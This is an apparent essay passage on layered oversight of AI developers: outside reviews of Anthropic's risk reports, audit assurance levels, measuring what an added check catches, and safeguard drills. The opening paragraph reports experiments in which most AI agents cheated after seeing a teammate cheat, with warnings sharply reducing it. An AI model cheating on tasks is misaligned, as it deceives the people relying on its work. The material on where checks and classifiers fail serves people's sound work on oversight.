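Extra checkers sometimes help a great deal. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents saw the work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest agent posted a warning, 12 did, and after two warnings only 2 did. The second warning only repeated the first, but it prevented most of the remaining cheating. In a separate experiment, warnings were less effective if the record had already accepted the cheat. In that case 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 percent when the cheat carried no label.

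People outside a company can notice what its own systems miss. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors were using models beyond their assigned work. The access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of the discovery.

A more deliberate example is METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, whose public version had understated how much AI was speeding up research. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The private version was already franker, so METR corrected what Anthropic told the public rather than finding something the company had overlooked. A colleague who shared the company's interest in a reassuring report might have let the understatement pass.

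METR went further in its criticism of the February report, pointing out that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. The acceleration METR measured later that year was of this kind. METR then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

These cases are evidence against the view that a second checker merely repeats the first one's mistakes. They don't show that extra checks are always worth doing, and published accounts tend to leave out reviews that found nothing.

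### Access and independence for outside reviewers

Outside reviewers need the developer's information but must be free to disagree with the developer. Mowshowitz (2026) gives an example of why access matters in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up much, but adding Anthropic's unreleased models made that argument untenable.

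The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic have varied. For the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. For the November assessment, about two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff had access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. Although Anthropic removed much of the evidence, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

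The November terms gave METR much more of the independence that a second checker needs. A reviewer who sees only the company's argument can find errors in its reasoning but will probably miss any errors in its evidence.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mainly assess particular systems. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. The highest level would rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon, but concede that the top two are not yet feasible.

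Access at these levels may include the inner workings of models, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient auditor. Several of the 48 authors have an interest in the proposal because they work for organizations that evaluate AI, including METR, but the requirements are sensible responses to the problems METR has faced.

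Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Anthropic planned to publish risk reports every three to six months. The Next Web noted in August that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's board, could demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so.

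### Measuring whether another check helps

A developer can measure how much a new check adds by planting known flaws and recording each checker's verdict before any checker sees another's. The useful figure is the share of flaws that the new check catches among those that all the existing checks missed. If the existing checks miss a share *m* of flaws, and the new check catches a share *d* of those, the share that escapes is

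m × (1 − d).

Suppose a developer plants 1,000 flaws and its existing checks catch 900. A new check catches 800 of the 1,000 when tested alone. If it were independent of the others, it would catch 80 of the 100 flaws they missed, leaving 20. If it catches only 30 of them, 70 remain. The new check is still useful, but it leaves more than three times as many flaws as an independent check with the same overall score would. Because only 100 missed flaws were tested, the true value of *d*, the share of missed flaws that the new check catches, could plausibly be between about 22 and 40 percent.

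The developer could also measure the harm a check causes by running a randomized trial like the hospital study outlined earlier. Such a trial is much easier to run with agents than in hospitals, because a developer can repeat a task thousands of times. The developer would need about 3,200 runs with the check and 3,200 without it to reliably detect a fall in harmful outcomes from 10 to 8 percent. Testing human reviewers would require a separate trial.

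Regular drills could find safeguards that are missing or depend on one another. Staff could send a harmless, specially marked request through every route people use to reach a model, and check that the classifier blocks it and the log records it. They could also switch off one safeguard at a time in an isolated copy of the system to see whether any others stop working. If Anthropic had sent such a request through its contractor platforms in May 2025, it could have found the missing classifiers and logs eleven months sooner.
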